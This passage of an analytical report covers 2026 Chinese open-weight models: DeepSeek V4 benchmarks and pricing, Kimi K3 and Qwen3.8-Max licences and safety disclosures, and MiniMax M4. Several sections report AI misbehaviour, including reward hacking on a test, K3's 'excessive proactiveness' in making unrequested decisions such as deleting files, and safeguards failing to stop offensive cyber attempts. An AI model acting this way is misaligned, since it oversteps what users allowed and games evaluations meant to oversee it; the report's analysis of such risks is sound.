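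Intelligence Index scores from April and July also can't be compared directly, because Artificial Analysis changed the tests in between. The previews of V4-Flash and V4-Pro scored 47 and 52 in April, and the new V4-Flash scored 50 in July. Comparing the 50 with the 52 would wrongly suggest that the new V4-Flash was still behind the V4-Pro preview.

DeepSeek also ran the July model's coding tests in its own harness, the software that gives a model its tools and runs it as an agent. Its note on the method does not say which harness the previews used. A harness built for one model can raise that model's score, and Dale suspected that this explained some of the improvement. Artificial Analysis tested both versions independently and measured a rise from 62% to 79% on the same test, which is 17 of the 21 points DeepSeek reported. Its preview score matches DeepSeek's almost exactly, and its July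 score is about four points lower, which gives a rough idea of how much the harness contributed.

The choice of tests is a more serious limitation. All nine tests in DeepSeek's table measure agent work, and two of them are internal to the company. They show that retraining made V4-Flash much better at the work DeepSeek was targeting, but the smaller gains elsewhere in the index suggest that the improvement does not fully extend to other tasks.

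### What the final V4-Pro adds

The July V4-Flash beat the April V4-Pro, which had not yet had the new training. Dale took this result as a sign that size does not decide performance on certain tasks. A fairer comparison became possible on 13 August, when DeepSeek released the final V4-Pro and its scores on the same nine tests.

| Test | Flash, April | Pro, April | Flash, July | Pro, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
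| Terminal Bench 2.1 | 61.8 | 72.1 | 82.7 | 87.9 |
| NL2Repo | 39.4 | 38.5 | 54.2 | 61.5 |
| Cybergym | 38.7 | 52.7 | 76.7 | 83.3 |
| DeepSWE | 7.3 | 12.8 | 54.4 | 62.7 |
| Toolathlon-Verified | 49.7 | 55.9 | 70.3 | 74.1 |
| Agents' Last Exam | 15.8 | 16.5 | 25.2 | 25.7 |
| AutomationBench (public) | 10.8 | 12.8 | 25.1 | 31.8 |
| DSBench-FullStack (internal) | 37.0 | 41.8 | 68.7 | 71.1 |
| DSBench-Hard (internal) | 25.8 | 31.1 | 59.6 | 67.2 |
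| Average | 31.8 | 37.1 | 57.4 | 62.8 |

Averaging such different tests is crude, but the pattern is clear. The larger model led by about 5 points in both April and the summer, and retraining added about 26 points to each model. On agent work, a few months of post-training therefore raised the average about five times as much as using a model 5.6 times as large.

The second half of this comparison is less tightly controlled than the first. DeepSeek did not say that it had redone only V4-Pro's post-training, although Artificial Analysis lists the final version at the same size as the preview. A 5-point lead is also close to the noise in these tests. On 21 August DeepSeek released an experimental V4-Flash that accepts images. The company described its text ability as on par with the July model's, yet it scored 4.9 points higher on DeepSWE and 4.0 points higher on DSBench-Hard.

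Outside measurements also show that V4-Pro's lead over V4-Flash was small. *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed* found that the final V4-Pro made large gains over its preview but held only a narrow lead over V4-Flash and was still roughly 10 points behind the best closed models. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, reported that the final V4-Pro scored 53 on a slightly revised version of the index, one point above Alibaba's small Qwen 3.8 27B.

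V4.1-Flash, which replaced V4-Flash on 10 September, falls outside the comparison because DeepSeek changed the architecture too. It has 552 billion parameters but uses only 8 billion for each token (Doets, 2026, *DeepSeek releases DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*). By DeepSeek's figures, it beat the final V4-Pro on Terminal Bench 2.1, 90.6 to 87.9, but trailed it on Humanity's Last Exam, 36.8 to 42.7. An update on 17 October raised its score on that exam to 42.6, so the results no longer suggest that small models might catch up on agent work but stay behind on academic questions.

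This makes the gap between laboratories harder to measure from any single release. V4-Flash rose from a score of 40 to within a point of OpenAI's budget model, GPT-5.6 Luna, in about three months, without a new main training run. Rankings from June and August would have given quite different impressions of DeepSeek, partly because of when the company last finished a round of post-training.

### Price per token and cost per task

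V4-Flash probably drew more attention for its price than for its scores. At launch it cost $0.14 per million input tokens and $0.28 per million output tokens. Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens for K3, about 54 times as much.

Customers pay for finished work, though, and models need very different numbers of tokens to finish it. Artificial Analysis therefore also records what it costs, on average, to complete one task in its index. Its figures for late July and August were:

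| Model | Developer | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash (July version) | DeepSeek | $0.03 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | $0.05 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | Meta | $0.40 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Google | $0.50 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | Alibaba | $0.54 |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | $0.57 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | $0.86 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Alibaba | $1.13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | $1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | $2.03 |
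| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | $3.15 |

By this measure K3 cost about 29 times as much as V4-Flash, a much smaller multiple than 54.

Qwen3.8-Max cost roughly twice as much per task as Qwen3.7-Max, even though Alibaba cut prices by at least a fifth, to $2.00 per million input tokens and $6.00 per million output tokens. The model must therefore have used at least 2.6 times as many tokens. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* attributes the cost to the number of tokens the model writes. The Decoder's *Qwen3.8 Max catches Claude Opus 4.8 but Kimi K3 still scores higher* also points to longer runs and larger inputs. On the office-work test, Qwen3.8-Max took 64 steps per task, compared with 14 for its predecessor, and its input grew 15-fold.

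Input grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, because a model keeps no memory between requests and the agent's software sends it the entire conversation again at every step. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, the software sends 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 14) tokens, or 210,000, over 14 steps. Over 64 steps it sends 4.16 million, about 20 times as many, although only 128,000 of them are new.

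Re-reading can cost more than writing. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 Max (0902)* reports that a September version of Qwen3.8-Max read 14.6 billion tokens and wrote 151 million in a later run of the index. At Alibaba's prices, the writing would have cost about $900 and the reading at least $3,650, assuming the cheapest rate for every token read.

### The discount for cached input

That lowest rate is for cached input. When a request begins with text the provider has already processed, the provider can reuse the stored keys and values and skip most of the computation. Most companies pass on some of the saving as a discount of about 90%. DeepSeek's discount on V4-Flash was 98% (Joos, 2026, *New Deepseek Flash model matches OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna*), so a million cached tokens cost $0.0028.

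With DeepSeek's 98% discount, repeated text costs a fifth of what it would with a 90% discount. In the 64-step example, the input would cost $0.58 at V4-Flash's launch price with no caching, $0.07 with a 90% discount and $0.03 with DeepSeek's. The same input would cost $1.26 on Qwen3.8-Max, where Alibaba charges $0.25 per million cached tokens.

A lower headline price can therefore come with a higher total cost. Because DeepSeek publishes the weights, other companies can sell access to the same model, and Doubleword's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* lists it at $0.09 for input and $0.18 for output, about a third below DeepSeek's launch price. But Doubleword charges $0.02 for cached input, so the 64-step example would cost 9 cents there, three times as much as at DeepSeek.

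DeepSeek's price of $0.28 for output was probably enough to cover the computing, though not necessarily the cost of training, since Doubleword offers output from the same model at $0.18. DeepSeek is often suspected of selling below cost to win customers, but an outside host like Doubleword, which did not develop the model, has less reason to do that.

A comparison from the autumn shows how much the price of cached input matters. On recent and nearly identical versions of the index, the final V4-Pro cost $1.77 per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813の知能、性能、料金の分析*, and Qwen3.8-Max cost $10.03. Alibaba charged only 1.5 times as much as DeepSeek for new input and for output, and Qwen used only 12% more input and 27% more output. But Alibaba charged almost six times as much for cached input. That must explain most of the difference in cost, perhaps along with how often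 each company's system recognises repeated text, which Artificial Analysis measures and includes in its costs.

Neither figure can be compared with August's, because the newer index uses longer and harder tasks. These raised Qwen3.8-Max's cost per task from $1.13 to $10.03, although its price per token had not changed.

### How US prices moved

The widely repeated claim that V4-Flash was more than 100 times cheaper than Claude Fable 5 was accurate, but it compared a budget model with a much stronger one. For a customer who wanted V4-Flash's level of ability, the alternative was GPT-5.6 Luna, which scored one point higher and cost about 5 cents per task. (Artificial Analysis put V4-Flash's advantage at about 60%. The rounded figures of 3 and 5 cents suggest 40%.)

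OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80%, to $0.20 and $1.20, around the time of DeepSeek's release, and cut the price of the mid-sized GPT-5.6 Terra by 20%. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* dates the cuts to the day before the release. OpenAI attributed them to efficiency gains, including code that GPT-5.6 Sol had optimised. Competition from China is also a plausible motive, since DeepSeek had been selling the V4-Flash preview at the same low price for months, but OpenAI did not cite it. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, released a week earlier, matched its predecessor's score and lowered the cost per task from $0.59 to $0.50.

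Among higher-scoring models, the Chinese ones were not always cheaper. Muse Spark 1.2 scored one point less than Qwen3.8-Max and cost about a third as much per task.

### DeepSeek's prices up to December

On 16 August, after 16 days at its launch price, DeepSeek raised its prices and began charging double at peak times. The table shows the off-peak price first and the peak price second, in dollars per million tokens.

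| Model | Period | New input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash | to 16 August | 0.14 | 0.0028 | 0.28 |
| V4-Flash | 16 August to 10 September | 0.22 / 0.44 | 0.007 / 0.014 | 0.66 / 1.32 |
| V4.1-Flash | from 10 September | 0.15 / 0.30 | 0.003 / 0.006 | 0.60 / 1.20 |
| V4-Pro | to 16 August | 0.435 | 0.003625 | 0.87 |
| V4-Pro | from 16 August | 0.66 / 1.32 | 0.022 / 0.044 | 1.98 / 3.96 |

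DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* defines peak hours as 01:00 to 04:00 and 06:00 to 10:00 UTC on weekdays. These are office hours in Beijing (09:00 to 12:00 and 14:00 to 18:00), while the whole US working day is off-peak. If DeepSeek's computers are busiest during Chinese office hours, most of its customers are presumably in China or nearby.

After the increase, V4-Flash was no longer cheaper than Luna. It had cost 3 cents per task at launch, and the new prices imply about 5 to 8 cents off-peak and 9 to 15 cents at peak, compared with Luna's 5 cents. V4-Pro became even more expensive. DeepSeek had cut V4-Pro's price to a quarter of the original in May, according to a headline on the page of 财新网's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash正式版发布 智能体基准测试远超V4-Pro预览版* (2026). That implies output cost about $3.48 in April, less than the new peak price of $3.96.

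V4.1-Flash reversed most of the price increase. Yotta Labs' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash Pricing* (2026) lists the same rates on 19 October, and DeepSeek's change log records no later change for the model. Off-peak input therefore costs about the same in December as it did in July, and off-peak output costs about twice as much.

The September release lowered the share prices of other Chinese companies too. MiniMax and Z.ai fell by more than 8% that day and Alibaba by more than 2%, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China's Deepseek Unveils V4.1-Flash Model* (2026), a Bloomberg story about price competition between Chinese and US developers.

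By then US companies were competing hard on cost. In September, Artificial Analysis listed the models that no other model beat on both score and cost per task. Most of the entries were OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra at its five settings. Claude Fable 5.1 was at the top, and two Chinese models, MiMo-V2.5-Pro and GLM-5.3-Flash, were lower down. V4-Flash had been on the list in July, but its successor, V4.1-Flash, was missing in September. V4.1-Flash still cost much less than some US models. In Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (Reasoning, Max Effort) vs. Grok 4.5 (high)*, it cost $0.27 per task, against $1.04 for Grok 4.5, which scored a point less. In November, Artificial Analysis (2026) named Meta's Muse Ember the cheapest model at its level.

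### How much people use the models

Usage data is much scarcer than price data. The best available figure comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests on to many models. Codersera's *DeepSeek V4 Flash Deep Dive* reports that, before the July release, V4-Flash was handling 29.2 billion input tokens and about 1.1 billion output tokens a day there. The ratio of 27 to 1 confirms that models also process much more input than they produce output in practice.

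At DeepSeek's list price at the time, this volume would have brought in at most about $4,400 a day, and less after the discount for cached input. A very cheap model can process a large share of the world's tokens while earning a negligible share of the revenue, so token counts overstate the commercial success of models like V4-Flash.

They also cover only one marketplace, OpenRouter, and leave out customers who go directly to DeepSeek, which says its search engine alone handles hundreds of millions of requests a day. Nobody can count how much companies use the weights on their own machines. Download figures wouldn't show this either, since one download may serve thousands of people or none.

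### Whether a good-enough model is enough

Lian Jye Su said Chinese models were in demand because many business tasks need only a good-enough model. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* gives the examples of sorting bug reports, reconciling invoices and answering customers' questions around the clock. Codersera estimated that in the spring Claude Opus 4.7 cost 42 times as much as V4-Flash to run through the Intelligence Index, and said a few more points were not worth that to most businesses.

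The opposing view is that the most valuable work goes to the best model, because tokens cost little compared with the value of getting the work right. DeepSeek's own table allows a rough test of this. On DSBench-Hard, its set of difficult coding problems, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 71.7% and the July V4-Flash 59.6%. Opus cost about $2.00 more per task on the index. If the extra cost was similar on DSBench-Hard, using Opus for 100 attempts would cost about $200 more and produce about 12 more successes. Opus would then be worth using if each success was worth more than about $17, which is less than the cost of an hour of a programmer's time. On the same assumption, a success would have to be worth more than about $56 on DeepSWE, where Opus led by only 3.6 points, and $400 on Agents' Last Exam, where the two were almost level.

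For difficult work by well-paid people, even a modest lead in ability justifies paying 60 or 100 times more for the best model. The cheaper model is the better choice when each task is worth little, when it does the job about as well, or when software can check the result. With such checks, a customer could run V4-Flash more than 60 times for the price of one attempt by Opus and keep an answer that passes, although a model that misinterprets a problem once may well do so every time.

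Customers can use more than one model. NVIDIA has released a free program, NeMo Switchyard, that sends each step of an agent's work to whichever model best suits it in speed, quality or cost, according to *Inside AI's Need for Speed*. If mixing models this way becomes common, Chinese models could handle most of the steps, while US companies' models handle the hardest ones and bring in most of the revenue.

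Some of DeepSeek's own customers also wanted to keep using a more expensive model. In September, DeepSeek told customers that V4.1-Flash had surpassed V4-Pro in performance, cost and speed, and that it would send all V4-Pro requests to the new model from September 14, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek formally launches V4.1 Flash, routes V4 Pro requests to Flash* (2026). It then dropped the plan "in response to user demand". V4-Pro costs between three and seven times as much as V4.1-Flash, depending on the kind of token. Some of those customers may have found V4-Pro better at their work, and others may have built products around it and not wanted to test them again.

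## Licences, withheld features and safety disclosures

DeepSeek's plan to move V4-Pro's users to another model would have affected only its API customers. Anyone running a downloaded copy could have kept using it. This independence is the main attraction of open weights, but the licence can restrict it, and it covers only the features in the download. Moonshot and Alibaba attached more conditions to K3 and Qwen3.8-Max than to many of their earlier open models, and Alibaba left several features out of the download.

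### What the licences allow

DeepSeek releases V4 under the MIT licence, the simplest of the four below, which it has used for its main models since R1. Anyone may use, change and sell the software as long as copies keep the copyright notice. Apache 2.0, which Alibaba chose for Qwen3.8-27B, is longer and also covers patents, but it too lets businesses of any size use the model without asking. The other two licences also grant broad permission, but make exceptions for large companies. The terms for Qwen3.8-Max are as reported in *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* and eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits*.

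| Model | Licence | Who must display the model's name | Who needs a separate agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | Custom | Products with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue | Hosting and work-assistant businesses with revenue above $50 million in 12 months |
| Kimi K3 | Custom (Kimi K3 License) | Products with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue | Hosting businesses with total revenue above $20 million in 12 months |
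| DeepSeek V4 | MIT | Nobody | Nobody |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Apache 2.0 | Nobody | Nobody |

Moonshot AI's licence uses a $20 million threshold in two rules. The display rule counts what one product earns in a month, while the hosting rule counts everything a hosting company and its affiliates earn in a year, from any business. Amazon would therefore need an agreement to host K3 even if it earned nothing from K3. The newsletter Interconnected called the hosting threshold "comically low", since almost every cloud platform that resells models is already above it. A hosting company above the threshold needs the agreement before it makes any commercial use of K3, including in its own products. Purely internal use is free for everyone.

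Moonshot defines hosting as giving customers "meaningful control over the inputs, parameters, or training data". It exempts marketplaces that only pass requests to other hosts and finished products in which K3 powers particular features.

The two custom licences differ in that last exemption. A company that sells a coding assistant and earns $60 million a year can build it on K3 without asking Moonshot, and at $5 million a month it doesn't have to display K3's name either. It would need Alibaba's permission to build the assistant on Qwen3.8-Max. A small cloud company with revenue of $30 million must ask Moonshot but not Alibaba.

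Alibaba sells work assistants of its own, which is probably why it wrote the rule that way. For a later model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, Qwen published a licence that defines an "AI Work Assistant" and gives two Alibaba products, Qoder and QwenWork, as examples. The newer licence is also stricter. It has no revenue threshold, so even a startup with no income must get permission before it hosts the model commercially. Users noticed, and one opened a discussion on the download page titled "Why isn't it Apache 2.0 licensed?" (MiniMax had gone further with M2.7, for which any commercial use requires written permission, according to BestHub.)

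Moonshot's hosting rule may already have affected prices. On the day the weights came out, Willison counted seven companies offering K3 through OpenRouter, most of them at exactly Moonshot's prices. Doubleword, which needs no agreement with DeepSeek, undercut DeepSeek's launch price for V4-Flash's output. A host that has to share revenue with Moonshot has less room to charge less than Moonshot does, although K3 is also much harder to run cheaply.

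A customer's rights also depend on where it gets the model. Databricks, a US data company, describes the Kimi models it offers as "proprietary" and prohibits customers from using them or their output to build anything that competes with the models. The K3 License contains no such rule, so a company that downloads the weights may train a competing model on K3's output.

### Is K3's licence a modified MIT licence?

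K3 has a custom licence, although many reports call it "Modified MIT". According to the newsletter roo, writers assumed that K3 had the same modified MIT licence that Moonshot had used for K2, K2.6 and K2.7 Code.

K2's licence was the MIT text plus one condition, the rule about displaying the model's name. ScanCode LicenseDB, a catalogue of software licences, lists it as *Moonshot AI Modified MIT 2025* and classifies it as "Permissive". The opening paragraph of K3's licence still borrows much of the MIT wording, but Moonshot dropped the MIT name and added the hosting rule. The MIT licence lets everyone sell the software without asking permission, and the hosting rule takes that right away.

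Neither K3 nor Qwen3.8-Max is open source in the usual sense, because the standard definition does not allow a licence to exclude particular kinds of business. Willison gave Moonshot credit for consistently writing "open weight" instead.

### What Alibaba kept for its paid service

According to Qwen's model card for the weights, the paid version adds vision input, answers without a reasoning stage, a million-token context window by default, and built-in tools. The table compares the first three features across the two Qwen downloads and K3.

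| | Qwen3.8-Max, paid | Qwen3.8-Max, download | Qwen3.8-27B, download | Kimi K3, download |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image and video input | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can answer without reasoning first | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Standard context window | 1 million | 262,144 | 262,144 | 1 million |

The lack of a non-reasoning mode mainly raises users' computing costs. The downloaded Qwen3.8-Max writes out its reasoning before every reply, however simple the question. Users can shorten the reasoning by choosing a lower effort setting, but they can't turn it off. The missing tools matter less, since anyone running an agent can connect it to other tools.

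Image input is the most revealing omission from the open-weight release of Qwen3.8-Max. Moonshot includes it in K3, and Alibaba itself includes it in the 27-billion-parameter model, under a licence with no commercial limits, so Alibaba was willing to release the feature but not with its best model. The most likely reason is commercial, because a customer who wants Qwen3.8-Max to read scanned invoices or check a screenshot has to buy that feature from Alibaba.

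### Whether the published scores apply to the download

Alibaba published a single table of scores with the weights, under the column heading Qwen3.8-Max. That is the name of the paid service; the downloadable model is called Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. Qwen describes the service as the official version "based on" the downloadable model, and does not specify on the model card which of the two it tested.

This may not matter much for most of the table. Nearly all of the 31 tests are text tasks, and for several of the coding tests Alibaba used a context window of 256K tokens, which the download can handle without adjustment. But a user could easily run the model under worse conditions than Alibaba did. For agent work, Qwen recommends allowing 262,144 tokens for reasoning and another 131,072 for the final response. The total of 393,216 is one and a half times the download's standard window, so following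 this advice requires the extended window. Vercel, a cloud company that offers the open version, limits the window to about 262,000 tokens and each response to about 131,000. Some hosts may also run 4-bit copies made by other organisations.

The harness, the software that runs the model, can also affect results. Moonshot AI warns that K3's output "may become highly unstable" if the harness fails to return all of the model's earlier reasoning to it at each step. A company that downloads the same weights and runs them in an incompatible harness could therefore get much worse results than Moonshot published.

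Alibaba's second place for images on Arena.AI does not apply to the downloadable model, which cannot process images. Scores for the September version of the service are also weak evidence of how the August files perform. Anyone using Qwen3.8-Max's results to measure how far *open* Chinese models are behind US ones should check which version produced those results.

### Why Alibaba opened a Max model

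Alibaba kept its best models closed well into 2026, and it had good commercial reasons to do so. Qwen3.6-Plus, for example, was available only by API, according to BestHub. According to Interconnected, Alibaba wanted to earn revenue from its most advanced models and get users accustomed to its cloud. Four motives might explain its later move to open weights: winning over developers, selling cloud services, keeping up with Moonshot and serving state policy.

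Alibaba has said little about its motives. The model card introduces Qwen3.8 by referring to "the widespread community adoption" of the two previous series, which suggests that the company wants developers to keep building on Qwen. This motive is plausible, but any company would be happy to state it publicly.

The terms of the release are better evidence because Alibaba gave up some adoption by choosing them. A company interested only in adoption would have used Apache 2.0 for the large model too, and included image input. Alibaba instead required its larger hosting competitors to negotiate, protected its own assistants, and recommended its paid API on the model card. These choices, along with the stricter licence for Flash-Next, fit a plan to use the free version to advertise the cloud service.

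Competition with Moonshot could explain the timing. Alibaba announced Qwen3.8 three days after K3's launch. It couldn't have trained a 2.4-trillion-parameter model in that time, but it could have decided to release the weights. If Qwen3.8-Max had stayed closed, K3 would have been the obvious choice for anyone who wanted to run a very large Chinese model themselves. The evidence is circumstantial, and no Alibaba executive has confirmed this explanation.

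Beijing's 2017 AI plan aimed to make China the world's "primary AI innovation centre" by 2030, according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026). On 17 July, two days before Alibaba's preview, President Xi Jinping told an audience in Shanghai that AI should be "a symphony of international cooperation". He promised cooperation with Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia through a new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, according to Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026). Models that other countries can run on their own computers suit that message. But the 2017 plan was already in force while Alibaba kept its Max models closed, so general state policy doesn't explain why the company changed course in 2026. Xi's speech shows that Beijing had reason to welcome the release, but it is not evidence that Beijing asked for it.

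Moonshot's first Kimi model was closed and attracted so little interest that the company opened the later ones, according to Interconnected. Moonshot also lacks the computers to serve everyone who wants K3, so it needs other hosts, and the licence lets it collect a share of what they earn. The company has told investors that it plans to list in Hong Kong within six months, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in *On Kimi K3*, by the blogger Zvi. Alibaba has a large cloud business and needs other companies' computers much less, which may be why it withheld more.

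### What the developers disclosed about safety

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes how developers can test for misuse with automated tests, red-teaming (in which experts try to get dangerous help from a model) and uplift trials (which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task). One automated test has 322 questions by virologists on practical laboratory know-how. Developers can also test whether a model refuses harmful requests, and whether it stays within its instructions when nobody is trying to misuse it.

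Qwen3.8-Max's model card has no section on safety, and none of the 31 tests on it measures whether the model refuses harmful requests. The nearest thing to a safety disclosure is a footnote about a test in which the model must write a whole software project from a description. Alibaba blocked commands that would have let the model download the finished project, "to prevent reward hacking" (getting a high score by cheating).

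None of the nine tests DeepSeek published for the July V4-Flash measures refusals either. One of them, Cybergym, measures how well a model can reproduce known security flaws in software, and retraining doubled V4-Flash's score on it. DeepSeek presented this large change in a potentially dangerous ability as one more improvement.

Moonshot AI disclosed more. According to a summary of its technical report, K3 found 16 previously unknown vulnerabilities in open-source systems but did worse at turning flaws into working attacks. It failed in 75% of cases on tasks that required taking control of an operating system's kernel, sometimes because it got stuck in unproductive debugging and sometimes because it submitted an attack without checking that it worked. These results don't measure what K3 will refuse to do. British and American government testers found that its safeguards did not stop it from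 attempting offensive cyber operations (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

A footnote on Hugging Face suggests the same thing. Moonshot's in-house coding test includes some cybersecurity tasks, so the company listed how often the US models refused. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused 10 of the 80 tasks. Claude Fable 5 refused one and passed 13 to a fallback model. Moonshot gave no figure for K3, presumably because K3 refused none of them.

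Moonshot's most practical warning appears in its launch post under the heading "Excessive proactiveness". Because Moonshot trained K3 mainly for long and difficult tasks, the model "may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf" when it meets a small problem or an ambiguous instruction. For example, an agent with access to a company's files might respond to a vague request to tidy up a project by deleting things that someone still needs. Moonshot advises users to set explicit limits in K3's standing instructions. The warning is candid, but it leaves users to prevent the problem, and it is missing from the model card, which people downloading the weights are most likely to read.

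Z.ai was the only one of the five companies to hold back a model's weights, those of GLM-5.3, for further safety evaluation. The newsletter AI Safety in China (2026) reported this staged release in September.

US developers usually publish much longer safety documents, though longer documents aren't necessarily better. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* describes misuse evaluation in general as immature and often opaque. The extra testing also delays US releases, so comparing release dates understates the gap between US and Chinese models. Zvi argues that DeepSeek looked closer to the US frontier than it was in early 2025 partly because it released R1 as soon as it could. If a US company spends two months testing a finished model and a Chinese company spends two days, the gap between their release dates will be almost two months shorter than the gap between the dates when the models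 were ready.

### Why released weights cannot be recalled

When a model runs only on its developer's computers, the developer can correct mistakes after release by filtering dangerous requests, banning customers, retraining the model or switching it off. The developer can't do any of this to a copy that someone else has downloaded. If Moonshot removed K3 from Hugging Face, existing copies would still run. A licence can make some uses of those copies illegal, but it can't prevent them.

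The released model still has its training to refuse harmful requests, but this isn't much protection because anyone who can train the model a little further can teach it to comply. Zvi thought it would be foolish to rely on such safeguards for a model whose weights were about to be released. K3's size offers some protection for now, since few people own a server that can run it, but people can rent one.

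*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) examines how much holding back a model's weights would achieve. If attackers can switch to a similar open model from another company, withholding one model delays them very little. This is a serious objection in a summer when several strong models came out within a month. If refusals can be removed from a model, they may mainly hinder small companies trying to defend themselves, because sophisticated attackers can strip them out and those companies cannot. The paper concludes that the evidence does not settle how long these delays are. The number of months by which open models trail closed ones is a poor substitute for measuring them, because attackers also need time to adopt a model and carry out an attack, and defenders need time to install a fix.

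The main counterargument is that open weights let outsiders check a model for themselves. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) did this within two weeks of the release. It covered honesty, persuasion, resistance to attempts to bypass safeguards, and dangerous knowledge, and compared K3 on Moonshot's own service with the released weights on another company's computers. Only Moonshot's service had a filter in front of the model. If the weights had not been released, outsiders would have needed Moonshot's agreement to test K3 without that filter.

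K3 reasoned before answering on Moonshot's service but not on the other host, so a difference in results could come from either the filter or the reasoning. Because the weights are public, anyone can repeat the comparison and change one thing at a time.

Outside inspection is a benefit of open weights that users of closed models can get only with the developer's cooperation. But it happens after release, which limits its value as a safety measure. If an auditor finds a serious problem two weeks later, Moonshot can fix its own service and publish a better version, while the flawed one stays in circulation. Releasing weights in stages, as Z.ai did, keeps most of the benefit and gives testers at least some time before the release becomes irreversible.

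### Government policy

By the time Moonshot released K3's weights, US officials were debating how to block or discourage the use of Chinese open models. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official whom Interconnected cites, doubts that courts would let the government ban people from simply downloading and running one. A court might treat the download as a transfer of information, which is exempt from the relevant controls.

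Moonshot weakened this protection with its new licence, which was meant to earn more from K3. A US cloud company that signs an agreement to host K3 is clearly doing business with a Chinese firm. The Commerce Department has the power to block technology transactions with "foreign adversary" entities on national-security grounds, though it has seldom used it. The government could also put Moonshot on a sanctions list. In either case US hosts might have to drop K3, while hosts of DeepSeek's V4 would have no contract for the government to block. Alibaba also sought to earn more from its open models, and the same reasoning should apply to any host of Qwen3.8-Max large enough to need its permission.

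Other US measures from the summer were poorly suited to open-weight models. Moonshot did not submit K3 to the White House's voluntary 30-day review for new models, according to Zvi. On 23 July, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require AI companies to keep the ability to shut down, throttle or suspend their models (Last Week in AI). They were responding to an incident at OpenAI, not to K3. No open-weight developer, including American ones, could meet this requirement if it were applied literally to downloaded copies.

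Official concern in China about AI risks grew in the weeks after the releases. AI Safety in China reported in September that the country's AI regulator had highlighted the risks of losing control of AI and of its use in biology. The same month, before a meeting between Xi and President Trump, a national standards committee published the third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework. The two earlier versions were non-binding guidance. Chinese developers continued to release large models after that, and Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro in November.

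## MiniMax's planned giant model and what it released

By July, unnamed people had told reporters that MiniMax was planning a giant model. On 3 December, the company launched M4, which has 2.74 trillion parameters and is almost certainly that model. MiniMax has not yet published its weights, whereas Moonshot and Alibaba published the weights of their giant models within weeks of announcing them.

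### From M3 Pro to M4

The Information reported on 8 July, the same day as Reuters, that MiniMax might release an open model with 2.7 trillion parameters as early as the third quarter. The Next Web's *MiniMax is building China's biggest AI model yet* (2026) summarises the article, whose two sources said the company called the model M3 Pro internally, though the name might change. MiniMax had launched its existing flagship, M3, only five weeks earlier, on 1 June.

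On 26 August, MiniMax told investors that it expected M3 Pro to have about 3 trillion parameters and planned more training on long tasks, according to National Business Daily's *MiniMax：未来MiniMax M3 Pro的参数规模预计提升至约3T* (2026). This was better evidence than the leak, because investors can hold a listed company to what it tells them. The new figure looks higher than the earlier one, possibly only because of rounding.

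MiniMax had not released a new language model by the end of the third quarter. It launched M3.1 Flash on 19 October, and the weights followed on 23 October, according to TechNode's *MiniMax releases open weights for 428-billion-parameter M3.1 Flash model* (2026). The model has 428 billion parameters and uses 23 billion for each token. SemiAnalysis' *minimax m3* gives the same figures for M3, MiniMax's June flagship. Companies usually reserve the name Flash for a smaller, cheaper model, so MiniMax was already treating M3's size as small. But the language models whose weights it had published had not grown since June.

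M4 is probably M3 Pro under a new name, though the launch reports don't say so outright. The size fits, and the July sources had warned that the name could change. The headline of Caixin's *MiniMax 2.74万亿大参数模型终发布 股价一度大涨48%* (2026) says that the 2.74-trillion-parameter model has "finally" been released. Eastmoney's *MiniMax发布3T级开源旗舰M4 已在国产芯片超节点上推理部署* (2026) calls M4 a "3T-class" model, which matches what investors heard in August. It seems unlikely that MiniMax has a second model of nearly the same size still to come, since the company says it is short of computing power.

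| | Reported on 8 July | Position on 5 December |
|---|---|---|
| Name | M3 Pro, may change | M4 |
| Total parameters | 2.7 trillion | 2.74 trillion |
| Rank by size | Would be the largest Chinese model | Slightly smaller than Kimi K3 |
| Launch | As early as the third quarter | 3 December, by API and in MiniMax's coding app |
| Weights | Open release planned | Promised after safety evaluations |

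### How M4 grew

M4 has 6.4 times as many parameters as M3, but MiniMax says 66 billion of them are active, only 2.9 times M3's 23 billion. If the company trained both models on the same number of tokens, M4's main training run took about 2.9 times as much computation. The active share fell from 5.4% to 2.4%, well below K3's 3.7% and Qwen3.8-Max's 4.0%. The "sixfold" increase in the headlines therefore mostly affects how much memory the model needs.

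MiniMax also handled long inputs differently from Moonshot and Alibaba. K3 and Qwen3.8-Max reduce computation by making about three quarters of their attention layers linear. M4 uses sparse attention in all 68 attention layers. Each layer divides the earlier tokens into blocks, uses a small index to estimate which blocks matter for the current token, and compares that token only with the tokens in those blocks.

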